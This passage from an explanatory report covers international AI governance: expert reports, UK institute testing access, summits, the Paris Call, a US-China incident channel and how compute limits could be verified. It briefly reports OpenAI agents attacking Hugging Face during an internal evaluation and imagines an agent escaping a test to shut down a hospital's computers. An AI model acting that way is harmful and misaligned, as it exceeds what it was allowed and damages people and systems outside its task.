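| **Mandate** | Countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a review of what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to make it safe. | The General Assembly asked in 2025 for assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts that do not prescribe policy. |
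| **Authors** | More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio | 40 members from every region, appointed by the General Assembly until February 2029 |
| **Governments' power over the text** | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts had the final say. | Governments voted on the members, who serve in a personal capacity and are responsible for the text. |
| **Latest edition** | February 2026 | July 2026, with updates and short briefs to follow |

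Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the two reports are less independent than they look. The UN panel includes scientists from China, which is an advantage over the Network of institutes. The United States voted against the panel's appointment.

Experts disagree on some of the most important questions. The International AI Safety Report describes a wide range of opinion on how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, and economists are divided on whether AI will reduce employment overall. The UN panel's mandate requires it to record disagreement as well as consensus. A scientific report can help negotiators see which of their disputes more evidence might settle, but it cannot make governments agree on the size of a danger.

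The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) shows how such a report can support negotiations. Its first assessment, in 1990, helped prepare the UN climate convention of 1992. Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later. But the last full round of reports took about eight years.

AI develops too fast for that. In late 2026, the UK institute gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a hacking test that it had expected to use for several months. The model solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The two AI reports come out faster partly because governments do not have to approve each line, but this also makes it easier for governments to ignore them.

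### Who can insist on a test?

Events in September 2026 showed that the UK institute's voluntary access to new models is fragile. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director told Parliament that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting any organisation outside the United States test it first. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

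The Trump administration withdrew the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The government also promised the institute another £120 million that month (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The money will pay for more testing but cannot guarantee access to the models.

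An institute with early access to a model still cannot delay its release. The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before it went on sale and published its findings two weeks after. OpenAI replied that the public version had stricter safeguards than the one the institute had tested. It is not publicly known whether the tests prompted any of those safeguards. If the institute had thought the safeguards too weak, it could have warned OpenAI and ministers but not stopped the launch.

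The European Union is the only member of the Network that can require a test and order a model off the market, because the AI Act gives it those powers. A drawback of compulsory testing is that developers may share less with an institute that can punish them.

Britain could pass a similar law, but it would have little power over a company that chose not to sell a model there. The United States has far more power to compel developers, since most of the leading ones are American, but CAISI also depends on their consent.

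## How far have governments got towards an agreement on AI?

Governments have agreed on AI principles, summit declarations and one broad treaty. None of these limits how capable a model developers may train or lets inspectors into data centres. In November 2026, six states and ten companies promised to work together on testing and warnings. The United States and China have also agreed to tell each other about serious AI incidents, though they have published few details.

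### Principles and voluntary reports

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in May 2019. The 42 countries that first signed up promised to promote AI that respects human rights, is transparent and secure, and has someone accountable for it. The principles are not legally binding and carry no penalties, although the OECD collects and publishes national AI policies. The G20 group of large economies, which includes China, endorsed a version of the principles a month later. Their clearest effect has been on legal language. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD does, which makes it easier for governments to write compatible rules.

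The Hiroshima Process applies to developers more directly. In October 2023 the G7 governments published an 11-point code of conduct, under which developers of advanced AI should assess risks before and after release, protect their models from theft and report on what the models can do. Since February 2025 developers have been able to answer an OECD questionnaire about how they follow the code. Twenty organisations did so in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Standard questions make companies easier to compare, but the OECD does not verify the answers. Nobody appears to have measured whether completing the questionnaire changed any developer's behaviour.

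### Four summits

Governments have also held a series of AI summits, each ending in a declaration that nobody can enforce.

| Summit | Who signed | Who stayed out | Main promise by governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No major AI power | Study the risks of frontier AI together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement | China | Work out when a model's risks become severe |
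| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China and India | The United States and the United Kingdom | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No major AI power | Spread AI's benefits more widely, by voluntary means |

The first summit, at Bletchley, led to the International AI Safety Report, and the second, in Seoul, prompted several companies to publish safety frameworks. But governments had still not agreed on common risk thresholds when they met in Paris nine months later.

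Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration. The British government thought it too vague about global governance and too weak on national security, while US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, which was less demanding. The United States and China have therefore each signed only declarations that did not require them to change what they were doing.

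### A treaty with large exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the ten signatories on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Parties must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to learn about the system and challenge the result. Governments must also assess AI's risks and consider whether to ban some uses. They report to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations but cannot impose penalties.

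The exemptions cover much of what worries people about frontier AI. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development before release, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. Several of the 2026 break-ins happened at that stage. Each party can also choose whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures.

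The treaty will enter into force only after five parties ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. No party had ratified it by its first anniversary in September 2025.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, alongside its scientific panel. All 193 member states can take part, as can companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly planned meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue covers only non-military AI and imposes no duties, so there is no compliance to monitor.

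Its main advantage is that it includes everyone. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them and only seven belonged to all. A forum this large is unlikely to agree on technical limits for frontier models, but countries that had no say in such limits would have less reason to help enforce them.

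### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, some by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signatories were six states (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia).

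The official lists of signatories conflict. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the six states and leaves out Sakana AI. The Canadian prime minister's office named only the six states, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). The leaders of the other three countries took part in the meeting, so the Dutch government may have counted participants as signatories.

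Governments, researchers and developers promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It would focus on cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could draw on the existing network of government AI institutes. The signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository. This could help with a weakness of the institutes' joint tests, in which the institutes concealed which model had received which score.

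Developers also promised to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The companies can decide for themselves what is appropriate, so a developer that refused to let outsiders test a model before release could still claim to have kept its promise.

The section on warnings is more tentative. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and quickly sharing information about serious ones, between companies as well as governments. They will explore whether a new mechanism for this would help. Governments make a firmer promise to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, to report systemic risks.

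The shutdown commitment requires developers to have a way to stop any model within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is important because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation. But the Call does not specify what should trigger a shutdown, how quickly it should happen or who should decide. The commitment also cannot cover copies that other people have downloaded. Mistral and Black Forest Labs both release models for download, and users can remove the safeguards. Developers acknowledged this risk in the Call without promising a particular remedy.

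### Who stayed out, and does the Call have any force?

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* points out that the list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU has the strongest AI law of any government involved.

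CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Call was too weak. The text supports that criticism because it sets no common limit on acceptable risk. In that respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which required each company to define its own limit. The French presidency's announcement also gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

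Supporters can reply that the Call covers governments and companies in one text and gives them specific work, such as building the repository. It also commits developers to comply with safety standards set by national authorities, but this commitment has an effect only where such standards exist. The Call remains open to new signatories. A month after the meeting, there was no public evidence that it had changed any test or release.

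### Two accounts of the US-China dialogue

The United States and China were discussing AI by 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led a first exchange in September. Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

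The two governments describe the September agreement in similar terms but disagree about what to call the technology. Their accounts differ more on the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| **The term "super intelligence"** | The two leaders agreed to use it. | China respects the American wording. |
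| **September agreement** | A channel for incidents, and talks on risks and benefits by November | A channel for incidents, and more talks on risks and benefits in November |
| **Shenzhen meeting** | Humans must take part in major military decisions, and the two countries will set "joint guardrails". | The two countries should coordinate more on safety risks and keep AI under human control. |

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese version of the Shenzhen meeting, and the American version comes from remarks Bessent and Trump made the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent saying humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but he also described the agreement as covering only major operations. The difference could determine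 whether a drone may choose a single target by itself. Without a published text, neither government can easily hold the other to either version.

Trump's "joint guardrails" are vaguer still, since he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) presents the remark as a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China.

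### Did the November exchange take place?

The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and officials had also planned a separate session on it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set the session for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of it, so it is unclear whether it took place.

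The two sides' plans for it partly overlapped. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested starting with a shared definition of a major risk, then setting rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. It also wanted more countries to have a voice.

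### What would make an incident channel work?

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers. China might suspect a deliberate attack. A quick and credible message from Washington could prevent retaliation, but first the company has to notice the incident and tell its government. Officials then have to decide whether it is serious enough to report and, if so, contact someone in Beijing with the authority to act.

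The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, argues that the US and China each need their own reporting rules for large AI companies before they can agree on a threshold. Both countries would probably also need dedicated technical staff. In July, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a channel between governments would have been no use until then.

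The channel would also have to carry incident reports that might reveal secrets. If a company reported exactly how its agent had escaped, the other country could learn about the model's capabilities or copy the attack. If the company left out too much, the other country might not believe the incident was an accident. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two governments protect such information.

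A hotline can work without the trust that a treaty requires, because both sides gain from avoiding a war over an accident. But it does nothing to slow the development of more dangerous models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

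The wider relationship between the US and China also makes agreement harder. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened to respond. Bessent argues that keeping America's technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China could reasonably see American talk of restraint as an attempt to protect that lead, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

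### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the Manchester summit in November 2027, WSOC-TV reports. He also said that humans had to remain in control of the technology. Burnham had already offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute at the Paris meeting.

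It is less clear what kind of agreement Burnham has in mind. G20 leaders usually adopt declarations, which are not legally binding, whereas states ratify treaties through their own legal procedures. The British government also speaks of a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National, and Burnham planned to outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida in December. A coalition could go ahead without the United States or China, but a G20 declaration normally needs the consent of both, so it may end up as general as the one from New Delhi.

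Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on testing after the Paris meeting but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. An agreement that set common tests and left enforcement to each country would be easier for Japan to accept, but it would also let developers look for the country with the weakest enforcement.

The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December also call for humans always to stay in control, but they place no duties on governments.

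### What governments want from a treaty

Support for a binding treaty is strongest on autonomous weapons. More than 120 states want a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, though the United States and Russia have resisted one. The Vatican has called since late 2023 for a binding treaty on the development and use of AI in general. Few governments have set out what such a treaty should require of frontier developers.

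The US administration opposes both slowing AI development and putting it under international control. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. A year later, Trump was still reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His remarks after Shenzhen suggest that he may accept an arrangement with China alone. That would be consistent with his earlier objection, since rules that bound both countries need not erode the American lead.

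After the Washington summit, China's foreign ministry repeated that China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). When the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries in November, a ministry spokeswoman called AI the common wealth of humanity and opposed exclusive blocs (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). This position appeals to poorer countries and also serves China's interest in resisting American chip controls. China is also pursuing bilateral talks, and agreed in November to set up an AI dialogue with Australia.

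Many poorer countries are more worried about being left without AI than about its most extreme risks. In July 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN on helping poorer countries to build and use AI. Poorer countries have little reason to accept limits on frontier models if the countries that already have such models keep all the benefits. The nuclear and ozone treaties offered civilian technology or money in return for accepting limits. An AI treaty could offer computing time or access to models, but some models would be too dangerous to share widely.

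### Could a small coalition make a difference?

The six states that signed the Paris Call produce roughly 7% of the world's economic output. Their influence over a foreign developer depends mainly on how much it would lose by leaving their markets. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in profit, including $700 million from these countries. It would do better to comply if they required an independent test that cost $50 million, but to leave if they demanded a worldwide delay that cost $3 billion. Adding the rest of the EU would raise the coalition's share to about a fifth and the profit at stake to about $2 billion, still less than the delay would cost.

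A small coalition can therefore probably obtain tests and incident reports but not a slowdown. Testing and warnings are also useful before everyone joins. If Canada's institute finds a flaw in a model and warns the Netherlands, both countries are safer even if China never takes part. A limit on capabilities needs wider membership, because a developer outside the coalition can keep working and overtake those inside it.

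Stricter rules could also fall mainly on the members' own companies, such as Mistral and Cohere. If these companies had to delay a model but American and Chinese companies didn't, customers might switch, and the coalition would weaken its own developers without making the most capable models safer. The coalition could reduce this problem by also applying its rules to foreign models sold in its territory, as the EU does.

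The Montreal Protocol, which only 24 countries signed on the first day, shows that a coalition can grow. But its members bought or made most of the chemicals it controlled, so their trade restrictions had force. The Paris Call's signatories have promised no such restrictions, and their public repository will give outsiders the same test results as members. That is good for safety but gives outsiders less reason to join. The coalition could reserve other benefits for members, such as early warnings about flaws that are too sensitive to publish. But if it withheld too much, China could dismiss it as another exclusive bloc.

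## Could an international AI agreement be verified?

Inspectors could probably verify a limit on the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of specialised chips and as much electricity as a small city. A much lower limit would be far harder to check, because a developer could break it with a few hundred chips. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were computing without learning the developer's secrets, and in mid-2025 most methods for doing this existed only as designs.

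### What an inspector would need to establish

Suppose governments agree to limit the compute that anyone may use to train a model. An inspector has to find the large clusters of chips, learn what they run and confirm that each declared training run stayed within the limit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the job into four checks:

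1. The declared work took place as described.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared clusters did no other large jobs.
4. There are no large undeclared clusters.

A government that wants to cheat will try to evade whichever check is weakest. If inspectors would catch 90% of false records but only 20% of hidden clusters, it will hide a cluster. In the racing example from the first section, a 20% chance of detection means the penalty must be five times the gain from cheating to deter it.

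A country can pass all four checks and still build something dangerous, because the agreed limit may be in the wrong place.

### Why chips are the usual target

Developers make AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm onto a small drive, but compute requires chips, which are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons to focus on chips. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and use a lot of power. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer. Governments can count chips and the operations they perform, and few companies make them.

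Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the concentration of the AI chip supply chain with that of nuclear technology. Each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. China is building its own chip industry, though, so the supply may become less concentrated.

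### A large training run in numbers

Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 50 times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The H100, an AI chip made by the US company Nvidia, can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at a standard level of precision. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose each one sustains 4 × 10¹⁴. The run then needs

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds.

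A developer could finish in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) with about 145,000 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling might double that. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the cluster would use about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth as much as the 960-megawatt Amazon campus that Belfield pictures beside a nuclear power station. Newer chips would need less power for the same work.

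A satellite could photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, an infrared camera could detect the heat, and the grid operator would notice the demand for electricity. None of this evidence would show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. It also would not show when a training run began. If the developer kept training in the same building for 200 days, the run would total 10²⁷ FLOP.

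### How a fixed limit weakens

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far more intelligent than humans would probably cause human extinction. The table applies this rate to the example and adds their judgement of how easily governments could find clusters of about each size.

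| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Could governments find the cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 200 MW | Yes, it would be hard to hide. |
| Same capability two years later | 16,000 | 23 MW | Probably |
| Same capability four years later | 1,800 | 2.5 MW | Unclear |
| Same capability six years later | 200 | 0.3 MW | Unclear, and close to the size where it becomes difficult |

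Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to look for smaller and smaller clusters and eventually monitor ordinary computers.

Distributed training creates a similar problem. A developer could divide the 145,000 chips among ten sites that each use about 20 megawatts. The run would still break a limit on total compute, but inspectors would have to find the sites and realise that they were working together. Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at this kind of training.

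A developer can also improve a model after its initial training, often with much less compute. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues would therefore limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, but 29 of the example's chips could reach that limit in 100 days. A developer can also get better answers by running a finished model longer on each question, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

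Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement is likely to limit AI capabilities indefinitely. They would use verification to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build models with the same capabilities. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences against threats such as biological weapons would be ready in time, so they would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient.

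### Methods that need little new technology

The simplest method is a chip registry. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique number and recording every transfer from the factory until the chip is destroyed. Reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry: Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Governments would also have to trace the chips that these companies had already sold.

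Inspectors can test a registry by sampling. Suppose a country has registered 3 million chips and secretly moved 145,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 100 chips chosen at random, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 290 chips for 100 days. If the country had moved only 290 chips, the same sample would have a 1% chance of exposing it, and inspectors would have to check about 31,000 chips to raise the chance to 95%. Sampling also can't find chips that were never registered, or reveal that a chip is missing if the owner can give its number to another chip.

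Site inspections have many precedents. The US nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and a 1987 missile treaty let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving former missile factories. In a data centre, inspectors could count the chips and examine the cables between them. With the algorithms of 2025, chips had to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one, so a cluster with slow cables could serve customers but would be poorly suited to training.

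Inspectors can use power readings and satellite images to find suspicious sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a government could build underground or underwater. But such construction would require unusual contractors, whose employees might reveal the project.

Whistleblowers could expose any kind of violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%. For a hand-picked team of 20, it would be 18%. A government could reduce the chance further by threatening everyone involved, so Baker and colleagues suggest that employees meet inspectors regularly and in person. Whistleblowing will also become less reliable if AI takes over more of the research.

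### Methods that examine the computation

AI chips could report what computations they run. Some already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. Some also offer confidential computing, which can run an agreed program on data from two parties without revealing either party's data to the other. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test an AI model confidentially.

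That pilot involved partners who wanted it to succeed. An international agreement would need chips that kept accurate records even if a hostile government owned them, and nobody had demonstrated such chips by mid-2025. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that was certified to a high security level. If a flaw is built into the hardware, the owner may have to replace the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 study, expected suitable security features to take another two to five years to develop.

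Inspectors could instead check the developer's records by repeating part of the training. The developer would supply its code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals. Suppose these copies divide the example run into 10,000 segments. Inspectors could choose 20 at random, run them again and compare the results. This would take 10²⁴ FLOP. If a tenth of the segments were false, inspectors would have an 88% chance of picking at least one.

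The inspectors would supply and control the computers for these checks. To protect its secrets, the developer would guard the building and monitor everything that left it. The only output might be "pass" or "fail".

Inspectors can't find undeclared work by repeating the declared work. To detect it, they could attach power meters or devices that copy some of the data passing between chips, then compare what the cluster could have done with what the developer declared. As with plutonium, measurement error matters more at a large site. In the example, a 5% error would leave 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained, enough for 25 secret runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each.

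Researchers had outlined these methods by mid-2025 but had not made them secure. They still needed a reliable way to detect records designed to fool the checks, and the meters might be needed on millions of chips. One closely related line of hardware research received only $4.1 million in grants in 2024. Baker and colleagues believe all the problems they identified have plausible solutions, but most of the solutions were untested and their paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

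### Two plans for an inspection agency

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and others called for an "IAEA for AI" in 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered an early draft, based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Belfield and the MIRI researchers have since described two very different agencies in more detail.

| | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
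|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Let frontier AI advance under common safety rules | Stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades |
| **Limits** | Extra checks above about 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that would rise over time | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and approval needed above 10²² |
| **Control** | An International AI Agency, probably without China | A council of the United States and China, each with a veto |
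| **Inspectors** | Document and remote checks first, visits to data centres later | Continuous monitoring on site, with US and Chinese approval of medium-sized runs |
| **Penalties** | Loss of access to advanced chips | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |

Belfield's agency would be one of four institutions, along with national regulators, a "Secure Chips Agreement" and possibly a joint project by the United States and its allies to build frontier models. The regulators would supervise their own countries' developers, and the agency would check that they followed common standards. Members of the chip agreement would sell advanced chips only to countries that passed these checks. This would give the agency real influence, because chips go out of date within a few years and a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. But Belfield expects disputes over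 espionage and export controls to keep China out, so the agency would not restrain the United States' main rival.

The MIRI draft treaty includes China from the start and is much stricter. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, using faster, less precise arithmetic than in the example. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

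The research ban would be harder to verify than the limits on chips, because a better algorithm may begin as an idea in one person's head, which satellites and power meters can't detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and propose that inspectors interview some of them and track where they work.

The draft also assumes that existing models can safely stay in use. According to the 2025 draft, those models could not yet do much to speed up AI research. But the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 expected their companies to automate that research soon. If existing models can do that, inspectors would have to monitor what people use them for as well as what developers train, which would be more intrusive and technically harder.

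Neither plan could stop a government from expelling the inspectors. A country that had the 145,000 chips in the example could then finish its run in 100 days, and other countries would have only that long to respond. Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them might extend the response time to a decade or more, but would also deprive people of useful AI services. Scher and colleagues decided to keep the chips and rely on monitoring.

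### Sovereignty, espionage and hidden clusters

Governments may refuse to admit foreign inspectors to data centres that serve their armed forces or intelligence agencies. Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other methods that didn't require permission to enter. Scher and colleagues would allow sensitive sites to have fewer visits and more automated checks. That might persuade governments to join, but it would also give them an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run.

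Smaller countries could object that the United States and China would control the inspections. The draft offers them continued access to chips in return, much as the nuclear treaty offered civilian technology. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could take part without formally joining. It is not a member of the nuclear treaty, but it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

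Espionage may worry developers more, because a dishonest inspector could steal a model that cost billions of dollars to build. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site. But for runs that need approval, its technical body could examine all the training code and data and ask for copies of the model. The system Baker and colleagues describe would reveal much less, but it depends on technology that was not ready in 2025. Countries might accept the risk of revealing some secrets if they thought AI was dangerous enough. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could have helped an attacker.

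Hidden clusters are the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government data centres probably did not exist, but warned that this could change as governments came to see AI as strategically important. Counting chips would therefore be easier if it started early. To hide the example run, a government would have to divert 145,000 chips, supply them with 200 megawatts and keep hundreds of people quiet. If registry checks, satellites and whistleblowers each had an independent 50% chance of exposing the run, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 87.5%.

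A 290-chip cluster could fit in an ordinary building and need only a few trusted staff, so each of those chances would be much smaller. Suspicion alone could damage the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who feared a rival's secret project might abandon the treaty and try to build superintelligence first.
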